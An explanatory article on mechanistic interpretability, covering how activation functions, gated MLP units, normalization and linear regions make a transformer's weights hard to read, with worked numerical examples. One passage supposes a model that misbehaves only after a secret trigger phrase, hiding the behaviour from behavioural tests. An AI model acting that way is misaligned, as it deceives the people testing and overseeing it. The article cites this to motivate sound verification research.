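# Why activation functions, normalization and superposition make a neural network's weights hard to read

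## What it means to read an explanation from the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function performs well on example data, and afterwards they stay fixed. Nobody picks them one by one, so the people who build a network know how it was trained but not what computation it learned. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover and explain that computation.

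Together with the network's layout, the weights determine everything the network does, and they are the same for every input, so they seem the obvious place to check such an explanation. But the check is hard to carry out in the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Activation functions pass a signal for some inputs and block it for others. Normalization rescales every signal by an amount that depends on all the other signals. Superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions, creates connections that serve no purpose. The number of routes through the network also grows with each layer and soon exceeds what a person could examine.

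### Testing an explanation with data and without

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two ways of studying a model. Behavioural interpretability treats the model as a black box and examines input-output pairs from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the parameters and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input. A mechanistic explanation is therefore a claim about what inside the model causes an output, not just a prediction of it. For example, "This layer retrieves factual knowledge about Paris" can be false, or describe only one of several causes, even when the model answers every question about Paris correctly.

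Most tests of such claims still involve running the model. A researcher feeds in text, records activations, perhaps disables a component, and compares the output with what the explanation predicts. A weight-based check uses only the network's parameters. The distinction depends on the evidence used, not on what is being explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), for instance, explains single weights by what each one does over the training distribution, the range of text on which the model learned, so its explanations concern the data as much as the weights.

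The two tests differ in how many inputs their results cover. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small language models that accept up to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The number of different full-length inputs to such a model has more than 9,600 digits, so a test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. If someone can show from the weights alone that one token always raises the score of another by a certain amount, the result holds for every input, including those nobody has thought to try.

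This reach matters most for determining whether a model will ever do something. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Recording activations does not solve this problem, because activation-based methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the researcher already knows which inputs to probe, as *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes. For example, if a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its outputs and activations will look ordinary on text without the phrase.

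In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks in which several rules all give perfect accuracy on data like the training data. The rules disagree only on unfamiliar data, where different models followed different rules. A perfect score on familiar data therefore did not show which rule a model had learned. The experiment is also evidence against the claim that only the weights can reveal this in advance, because Li and colleagues predicted each model's rule from attention patterns recorded on familiar data. But when they disabled the components behind those patterns, they found that some suppressed the predicted rule, so the patterns could be used to predict the rule but did not explain what caused the model to follow it.

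Another reason to study the weights is that they contain every cause of a behaviour, whereas a study of activations can find one cause and miss the rest. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, suggest that one could add up the weights an explanation leaves out to prove a limit on how wrong the explanation can be. In a small demonstration, they used the weights of an image classifier, without running it, to construct patterns that make it misread handwritten digits. Their classifier was unusual in lacking the activation functions that ordinary networks apply to each unit.

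### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first uses the embedding matrix W_E to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own residual stream. No layer overwrites the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

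A standard transformer then passes the residual stream through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position i, a head computes a set of attention weights A_ij, one for each position j up to and including i. They are positive and sum to one. The head obtains them by comparing the vectors at the two positions through a pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K. It then adds to position i the sum over all j of

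A_ij × W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The matrix product W_O W_V is fixed and determines what the head carries across. The attention weights depend on the text and determine where the head carries it from. (Despite their name, attention weights are activations and not parameters.)

An MLP layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, W_in, which yields one number for each of the layer's units, or neurons. The layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. It applies an activation function, such as ReLU or GELU, to each number separately, then multiplies the results by a second matrix, W_out, to get a vector of the residual stream's width.

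Most transformers normalize the residual stream before it enters an attention or MLP layer, dividing each token's vector by a measure of that vector's size. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

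### The zero-layer transformer

If one removes every block, and the normalization with them, only the embedding and the unembedding remain. Elhage and colleagues call the result a zero-layer transformer. Its logits are

T = W_U W_E

applied to the current token. For a vocabulary of n tokens the product is an n × n table, and each entry is the fixed effect of one token on the prediction of one other.

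An invented example with three tokens, "Barack", "Obama" and "spoke", and a residual stream of two dimensions shows how the reading goes. Let the embedding vectors, the columns of W_E, be (1, 0) for "Barack", (0, 1) for "Obama" and (−1, −1) for "spoke". Let the unembedding vectors, the rows of W_U, be (−1, −1) for "Barack", (2, −1) for "Obama" and (−1, 2) for "spoke". Each entry of the product multiplies an unembedding vector by an embedding vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The logit of "Obama" after "Barack" is therefore 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2. The whole table is:

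| Logit of the next token | after "Barack" | after "Obama" | after "spoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| "Obama" | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| "spoke" | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The softmax of the first column gives "Obama" a probability of about 91 percent. Suppose someone explains the model by saying that it continues "Barack" with "Obama" regardless of the earlier text. The first column is enough to confirm this. The model has no attention heads to bring in information from earlier positions, so the logits after "Barack" are always −1, 2 and −1. Nine numbers describe the model completely, so a person can check any claim about it against them.

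A trained model of this type has only the current token as input, so the best its table can do is approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token (the bigram statistics). The product W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, as the path from a token to the logits that bypasses all the layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

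The example also shows why we have to read products of matrices rather than the stored numbers. If we rotate all six vectors by 90 degrees, "Barack" has the embedding (0, 1) and "Obama" has the unembedding (1, 2). Every stored vector has changed, but the product of these two is still 2, and the other entries of the product matrix are also unchanged. The same holds for full-size models as far as the residual stream is linear. We can rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it or add to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so a single entry of W_E means nothing on its own.

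### Virtual weights

The same multiplication connects any two layers, however far apart. Suppose a unit in an early MLP layer adds its activation times the vector (1, 2) to the residual stream, and a unit in a much later layer has input weights (3, −1). The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. Ignoring normalization, if the early unit has an activation of 5, it contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to the later unit's input by the direct route through the residual stream. The 1 is called a virtual weight because it connects the two units but is calculated from the stored parameters rather than stored itself. The virtual weights between two whole layers form the matrix W_in W_out, where W_in comes from the later layer and W_out from the earlier one.

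Virtual weights can also connect features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activation space. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) separates the influence of one feature on another into a part that depends on context and a part that does not. Along the direct route through the residual stream, the influence equals the first feature's activation times a virtual weight that is the same for every input. Influence that travels through attention heads also depends on the attention weights, which change with the text.

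Ameisen and colleagues obtained their features by training a substitute for the MLP layers to imitate the layers' outputs on a large body of text. They caution that even a substitute that imitates the layers perfectly on that text may compute a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Virtual weights between such features don't depend on any particular prompt, but a check that uses them is still limited by what the training text covered.

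### What the 2021 framework achieved and what it left out

Elhage and colleagues used products of this kind to study transformers with one or two attention layers. In a one-layer model, each head contributes a table W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives the effect of every token on every logit per unit of attention. A second table shows which tokens attend to which others. Reading the two together revealed mistakes that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict.

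They also used the tables for something close to a weight-based check. They proposed that certain heads in a two-layer model, which they named induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If so, one matrix should match tokens with themselves and another should raise the score of whichever token the head attends to. Matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it leaves otherwise unchanged). All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. This is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens that it should copy. A test with data also supported the explanation, since the heads still found and continued repetitions in sequences of random tokens, which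 are unlike ordinary text.

The models behind these results had no MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness. They thought their method would apply to even less than the remaining third of a full model, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) attributes the long habit of treating MLP layers as indivisible blocks to the layers' activation function.

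The equations also ignore layer normalization, although the trained models used it. One can merge most of it into the neighbouring matrices, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains. The equations also leave out biases, the constants that many layers add to their results, but an extra dimension that always equals one reproduces biases exactly.

The logits of these models become a linear function of the tokens only if we first record the attention weights for a given text and hold them fixed. The tables of effects are valid for every text, but the amounts by which a head multiplies them depend on the text.

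### Three ways a weight-based check fails

A check that succeeds in the zero-layer transformer can fail in a full one for three distinct reasons.

With a *varying effect*, the check has no fixed number to use. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so adding 1 to a unit's total input raises its output if the total was 2 but does nothing if it was −3, even though the same weight delivers the extra input.

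A *misleading weight* is a fixed number that does not show what matters. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight on the direct route from the token "IN" to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model does add this weight to the logit every time, but a reader would be wrong to take it for something the model had learned about language.

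When there are *too many terms*, every number is fixed and may be meaningful, but nobody can examine them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single attention head in a one-layer model has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of such a model to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once.

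## Activation functions: a unit's effect depends on the whole input

Without the activation function, an MLP layer's two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, W_out W_in, which a reader could check the same way as the table of a zero-layer transformer. The activation function prevents this by making each input's effect depend on the other inputs.

### A ReLU layer as two matrices with gates between them

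For any one input x, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying each unit's total input, its pre-activation, by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is positive. If we put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix D(x) and fill the rest with zeros, the layer becomes

W_out D(x) W_in x

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses the same diagonal matrices to follow an input through several layers. Each unit's diagonal entry in D(x) is 1 if its gate is open and 0 if it is closed.

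Once we know D(x), the effect of input j on output i is a sum over units. Each unit k contributes the product of its input weight for j, its gate, and its output weight for i. If every gate is open, D(x) is the identity matrix and the layer's map is W_out W_in. If some gates are closed, their terms drop out of the sum, and W_out W_in is correct only if the missing terms happen to sum to zero.

The product of a layer's weight matrices, W_out W_in, can be zero even when the input affects the output. For example, suppose a layer has a single input x and two units, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 each. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which suggests that the input has no effect. But the true coefficient is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The product is wrong for every input except zero because it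 adds the contributions of both units, which are never active together.

### A single neuron worked through

A single neuron is enough to show why no better choice of fixed number would help. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let the neuron compute ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both inputs have a weight of 1. A third input, x3, has a weight of −5 and is 0 in the first four rows of this table:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Pre-activation | Output |
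|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

The unit outputs 0 when only one of x1 and x2 is on, and 1 when both are on. Switching on x1 therefore has an effect of 0 when x2 is off and 1 when x2 is on. Neither effect equals the 0.5 that each input would get if we split the credit equally.

The third input, x3, has a weight of −5, but switching it on when x1 and x2 are both on lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. If x1 or x2 is off, x3 has no effect because the output is already 0. While x3 is on, x1 and x2 have no effect either.

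Each weight in this example gives the exact change in the pre-activation, just as a virtual weight gives the exact contribution of an earlier unit to a later unit's input. But to explain what the model does, we need the change after the activation function, and the size of that change depends on the whole input.

### The modifier vector

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, gives a definition of the gate that covers any activation function σ. For a layer with input weights W, the modifier vector m(x) has the entries

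m(x)_i = σ(Wx)_i / (Wx)_i

Each entry is a unit's value after the activation function divided by its value before, and is undefined when the value before is exactly zero. For ReLU, the entries are the zeros and ones on the diagonal of D(x).

Multiplying the pre-activations by m(x), entry by entry, gives the layer's activations. Sharkey therefore treats m(x) as the part that selects which features the layer produces, and argues that explaining how it arises from the input features would be a large step toward explaining the layer. But the numerator of m(x) is σ(Wx), the activations themselves, so one has to run an input through the layer before one can write down m(x). Sharkey calls this circular, since m(x) was meant to explain those activations, and concludes that the way a standard MLP layer constructs its features cannot be decomposed.

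A ReLU gate is open exactly when its pre-activation is positive. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so the weights at least show the condition for opening each gate, which for the neuron above is x1 + x2 − 5x3 > 1. The weights alone don't show whether a given input meets the condition, because that depends on all the inputs to the unit at once, and in a deep network those inputs depend on the gates of earlier layers. Finding out whether a gate in layer 20 is open generally requires choosing a text and computing the first 19 layers.

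### Gates that are partly open

GPT-2 and other language models of its generation use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU multiplies a pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is smaller than z. This multiplier is about 0.02 at z = −2, 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2, so a unit can pass on any fraction of its pre-activation between 0 and 1.

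If we replace ReLU with GELU in the neuron with two inputs, the output is −0.16 with both inputs off, 0 with one on and 0.84 with both on. Turning on either input alone raises the output by 0.16, and then turning on the other raises it by 0.84. An input's effect still depends on whether the other is on, but it is no longer either zero or the input's full weight.

Smooth gates also scale a unit's whole pre-activation differently from a small change to it. An open ReLU gate passes both through unchanged. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU multiplies the pre-activation by 0.16, but the slope of the function is about −0.08, so a small increase in the pre-activation slightly lowers the output. An explanation of a GELU network therefore has to specify whether it describes a unit's whole contribution or its response to a small change.

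### The gated units of current language models

Models such as Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen use a different kind of MLP layer, known as SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) * W_up x)

The asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and has nearly the same shape as GELU. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the input, the gate reading and the up reading. It applies SiLU to the gate reading and multiplies the result by the up reading. W_down has the same function as W_out.

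We can still write the layer as W_down D(x) W_up x, with the values SiLU(W_gate x) on the diagonal of D(x). But these values no longer stay between 0 and 1; they can be large, or as low as −0.28. The product W_down W_up is the layer's true map if every gate has a value of 1, which requires every gate reading to be about 1.28. Nothing in the model makes that reading especially likely, so there is even less reason to treat W_down W_up as a description of this layer than to treat W_out W_in as a description of a ReLU layer.

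The sign of a unit's output can also flip:

| Gate reading | Up reading | SiLU of the gate reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A ReLU unit either adds a positive multiple of its output vector to the residual stream or adds nothing. A gated unit may add the vector on one token and subtract it on the next. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of a gated unit's up weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged. So even if a unit's output vector is clearly aligned with the token "again", we cannot tell from that vector alone whether the unit promotes or suppresses the token.

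In a gated layer, an input's effect changes continuously, not only when a gate switches, as in a ReLU layer. When the gate reading is well above zero, SiLU barely alters it, and the unit's output is close to the product of two weighted sums. If the gate reading is x1 and the up reading is x2, the effect of x2 is roughly x1, so it changes whenever x1 does. Without the SiLU, the output would be exactly that product and the unit would be bilinear, like those in the image classifier that Pearce and colleagues analysed from its weights.

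### Gate patterns as linear regions

A ReLU gate is either open or closed, so n units have at most 2^n gate patterns. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Inside each region, D(x) is constant in every layer, so a network made only of ReLU layers reduces to a single affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. In principle, one could check each region's function from the weights, as in the zero-layer transformer.

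Stargalla and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. Their network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. Six gates allow 64 patterns, but only seven of them occur, and the network's output is always one of three functions: 0, −x or −y. Researchers do not agree on what to count here. Of the six definitions of a linear region that Stargalla and colleagues found in the literature, some count patterns and others count pieces of the resulting function, so this one network has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. (They also prove that exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer.)

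A network can have far fewer activation patterns than are possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that a ReLU network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights has on average at most about (CN)^d/d! regions in a given volume of input space, where C is a constant. This bound does not include the number of layers, although earlier work had emphasised that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with it.

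The proof depends on conditions that training might break, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in trained networks. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions that crossed a plane through the input space. The count started near N²/2, as the theory predicts for two dimensions, then fell slightly and recovered during training. In a harder test, a network of 96 neurons had to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that favours many regions. The theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for this network, and training raised the count by a small factor at most. In comparison, 96 gates allow 2⁹⁶ patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

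This result is of limited use for language models. The bound is small only when neurons far outnumber input dimensions, and for networks with fewer neurons than inputs it is 2^N. A transformer's MLP layer has many neurons, but it also has many inputs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, which read a vector of 768 numbers. If these were ReLU neurons with their boundaries in general position, the standard formula for one layer would give a number of regions about 750 digits long, while the number of conceivable patterns has 925 digits. Most patterns would therefore be impossible, but there would still be far too many left to list.

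If neighbouring regions behaved alike, nobody would need to list every region. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed explaining networks by groups of nearby regions. Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one unit's gate, so their affine functions should be similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. For smooth functions such as GELU, they refer to an extension of the theory that treats each unit as a probability-weighted mixture of its open and closed versions.

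Their experiments gave this idea partial support. When they grouped inputs to GPT-2 Small by gate pattern alone, ignoring the size of every activation, the groups often made sense. One group contained expressions for spans of time, and another contained decimal points. In an image classifier, boundaries were packed more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but absent before training. Black and colleagues also expected the classifier to change its answer where a growing activation vector crossed many boundaries, but the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse. They found that many directions kept one meaning across all the regions of a layer, which suggests that the regions may often be finer than an explanation requires. They were unsure whether the benefits of the approach outweighed its drawback that a direction's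 meaning is guaranteed only locally.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) suggests the same for language models. It describes regions of the residual stream where small changes hardly affect the output, and presents indirect evidence that these regions are much larger than the polytopes. The pattern appeared in several families of small models, though not in Gemma. If it holds more widely, a model has far fewer distinct behaviours than gate patterns. But researchers find these regions by running the model, and the regions provide no coefficients for checking the model from its weights.

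### Why effects must vary in any useful network

We can't avoid the problems activation functions cause by designing an architecture in which every effect is fixed, as a short argument shows.

Suppose that each input x_i has a fixed effect c_i on the output, meaning that raising x_i by some amount changes the output by c_i times that amount, whatever the other inputs are. We can get from the all-zero input to any other input by changing one entry at a time, adding up the effects on the way. The output must therefore be

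f(x) = f(0) + c_1 x_1 + … + c_n x_n

which is an affine function. Stacking affine layers only gives another affine function, so depth would add nothing.

An affine function is too weak for most of what people want from a network. For example, a model that scores how favourable a film review is should score "good" above "bad", but "not bad" above "not good". If the word "not" had a fixed effect, it would shift both scores by the same amount and could not reverse their order. Turning the final scores into probabilities would not help, because that step preserves the order. So in a network that handles negation, the effect of "not" must depend on the rest of the input.

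This argument doesn't establish which parts of the network make a unit's effect vary, or how much it varies. Attention weights also change with the text, so they can account for some of the variation. The effect may also vary little in practice, because a network could be close to affine over most of the inputs it receives.

A weight-based check may still be possible when a unit's effect varies with the input. In the function x1 × x2, the effect of x1 is x2, which varies without limit. Yet a single fixed coefficient, the 1 in front of the product, describes that variation completely. A weight-based check therefore depends on whether a manageable set of fixed coefficients can describe how the effects vary.

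If its inputs are always 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes exactly x1 × x2. Adding a third input with weight −1 changes this to x1 × x2 − x1 × x2 × x3, which needs only two coefficients. These formulas are no longer exact if the inputs can take fractional values. For example, when x1 and x2 are both 0.75, the two-input neuron outputs 0.5, but their product is 0.5625. Even when the inputs are always 0 or 1, describing a unit's varying effect with fixed coefficients can require many terms, because a function of n such inputs can need up to 2^n coefficients.

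### What the angles between a neuron's weights show

Some facts about a gated unit are the same for every input, and Gerstner and Schütze set out to see how much they reveal. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors: the gate vector and the up vector, with which it reads the residual stream, and the output vector, which it adds to the stream or subtracts from it. All three have the same length as the residual stream, so one can compare their directions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes:

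| Class | Output vector against up vector | Output vector against gate vector | Typical effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | strengthens the direction it responds to |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | perpendicular | strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | weakens the direction it responds to |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | perpendicular | weakens one direction if another is present |
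| Proportional change | perpendicular | aligned | adds or subtracts the gate direction in proportion to the up reading |
| Orthogonal output | perpendicular | perpendicular | writes a direction unlike either of those it reads |

("Aligned" covers both similar and opposite vectors, because the sign symmetry makes the difference meaningless there.)

They classified every MLP neuron in 12 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose results they describe as typical, 25 percent of the neurons fell into one of the first five classes, and up to 50 percent did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Two random vectors in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so shares like these do not arise by chance. Without using any data, they found that neurons in the early-middle layers of all 12 models tended to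 reinforce what they read, and that this tendency shifted towards removal in the last layers.

The pattern may be specific to gated units. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, which uses plain GELU, the depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers.

The classes are less informative about what a particular neuron does on a particular text. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B has an output vector associated with the word "again". It strengthens "again" on tokens such as "once", where that word is a plausible continuation, although its class suggests it should weaken it. The gate reading on these tokens is slightly negative, and SiLU turns it into a small negative number, which reverses the neuron's effect. The same neuron's gate and up readings were often positive together on real text, even though the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), which should make this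 rare. Gerstner and Schütze found both results by running the model on a sample of 20 million tokens.

Angles are also an imperfect guide to meaning, because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron can use two such vectors to detect the same concept twice, which narrows the range of inputs that activate it. One OLMo neuron detects the word "well" this way, although the angle alone would suggest that its two vectors detect unrelated things. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they chose their case studies for ease of interpretation, all from the last few layers, so neurons elsewhere may be harder to match with a concept.

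### How far GELU departs from addition

If the inputs to a trained layer interact only weakly, a reader might be able to treat the layer as additive without much error. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly inputs interact in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

They first approximated the layer's input matrix, W_in, by the product of two matrices consisting mostly of zeros, with 1,536 units between them. These units come from the approximation and are not the layer's neurons. Each one depends on a few entries of the input and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the pre-activations, so their contributions add up before GELU. The experiment tested how much of this additivity remains after GELU.

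For two units i and j with contributions c_i and c_j, and a full vector of pre-activations h, they computed

GELU(h) − GELU(h − c_i) − GELU(h − c_j) + GELU(h − c_i − c_j)

The interaction between two units is the difference between the effect of removing both and the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. This difference was multiplied by W_out to see what reaches the residual stream. Its typical size over 8,192 tokens was then divided by the geometric mean of the typical sizes of the two separate effects. The resulting ratio is 0 if the effects add exactly. For comparison, it is 1 for the two inputs of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) when both are switched on, and 0.81 if GELU replaces ReLU.

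Yan and colleagues restricted the test to the 128 units with the strongest influence on the output, which form 8,128 pairs. The ratio averaged 0.093. It was at least 0.10 for 2,130 pairs and at least 0.15 for 113, and the highest value was 0.221. So nearly every pair interacted, but no pair came close to behaving like the neuron that needs both its inputs. The ratios may be low partly because each unit influences many neurons at once, so a strong interaction in one neuron makes up only a small part of the total.

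The 9 percent average does not show that interactions are negligible, because it measures one pair of units at a time and each unit interacts with many others on the same token. Whether these interactions cancel or add up depends on their signs, which the ratio omits, and the test did not cover groups of three or more units. The test also covered only one layer of a small model with plain GELU gates. Interactions could well be stronger in a SwiGLU layer, which multiplies together two values computed from the input, but Yan and colleagues did not repeat this measurement on the larger gated models they studied.

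## Normalization: every contribution is rescaled by all the others

A transformer divides the residual stream by a number called the normalization scale before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the unembedding. This scale depends on everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so even a unit's pre-activation is not a fixed weighted sum of earlier units' contributions.

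### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and what folds into the weights

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector x with d entries and mean μ, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ * (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √(average of (x_i − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm omits the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ * x/r, where r = √(average of x_i² + ε)

The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use RMSNorm.

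Most of these operations are linear and can be built into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the algebra. If the next layer multiplies by W and adds b, replacing b with b + Wβ and then multiplying each column of W by the matching entry of γ makes the separate gain and bias unnecessary. Subtracting the mean is also a fixed matrix multiplication. Applying it to everything the embedding and the layers add to the stream keeps the stream's mean at zero, so σ equals r.

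After these steps, both kinds of normalization consist of a single operation, division by the scale. No fixed matrix can replace it, because the scale is a different number for each token. (The division does preserve the freedom to rotate the residual stream, since a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged.)

### An example with two numbers

Consider a residual stream of two dimensions, ignoring ε and the gain:

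| Residual stream | Scale r | First entry after RMSNorm | Second entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 7.07 | 0.85 | 1.13 |

Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and an earlier attention head added the vector (0, 4). Disabling the head leaves the first entry at 3 before normalization but raises it from 0.85 to 1.41 after normalization. The input to a later unit that reads only the first entry therefore grows by two thirds, even though the unit's virtual weight with the head is zero because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are perpendicular.

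Normalization can also cancel a change to an entry that a unit reads. When the stream is (3, 0), doubling the first entry has no effect on a unit that reads it with a weight of 1, because the scale that divides the entry doubles too.

### The derivative

For a small change Δ to the residual stream x, the normalized vector changes by

(1/r) × (Δ − (u · Δ) u)

where u is x divided by its length, and ε is again zero. The bracket removes from Δ whatever part points along the stream. For x = (3, 4), u is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.1 to the first entry raises its normalized value by 0.018 and lowers the normalized second entry by 0.014. If the scale had stayed at 3.54, the first entry would have risen by 0.028 and the second would not have moved.

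If Δ points exactly along the stream, the bracket is zero, because making the vector 1 percent longer also makes the scale 1 percent larger, and the two changes cancel. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that at the final normalization the gradient of any loss is zero in this direction, so training cannot improve the model's predictions just by lengthening the last vector. With a nonzero ε, the cancellation is not quite complete. The remainder shrinks rapidly as the vector grows, according to a formula derived in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). With ε = 0.00001, stretching (3, 4) by 1 percent lengthens the normalized vector by roughly one part in a hundred million.

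### What the final scale leaves unchanged

The final normalization divides every logit at a given position by the same positive number, the scale, so it does not change their order. If one head supplies 30 percent of a token's logit before the division, it still supplies 30 percent afterwards. A reader who wants to know only which token has the highest logit, or which component contributed most to it, can ignore the final scale.

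Dividing by the scale doesn't change the order of the logits with RMSNorm, but it can with a LayerNorm that has a bias, because the bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 before the division, and the bias adds 0 and 0.5. With a scale of 1 the results are 2 and 1.5, but with a scale of 4 they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second token ranks higher.

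Even without a bias, the scale changes the probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, logits of 4 and 2 give the leading token a probability of 88 percent. If the scale doubles, the logits halve to 2 and 1, and that probability falls to 73 percent. A larger scale brings the probabilities closer together without changing which token is most likely.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer appear to affect the output mainly through normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), following earlier work by Stolfo and others, defines confidence neurons as those with large output weights that influence all logits almost equally. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit, so such a neuron appears from its direct weights to do almost nothing. But its large output vector lengthens the residual stream,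 and the final normalization then shrinks all the logits.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has three dimensions and that tokens A and B have the unembedding vectors (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). With a stream of (3, 4, 0), RMSNorm and softmax give B a probability of 80 percent. If a neuron then adds (0, 0, 12), which is orthogonal to both unembedding vectors, B's probability falls to 63 percent, even though the virtual weights from this neuron to both logits are zero.

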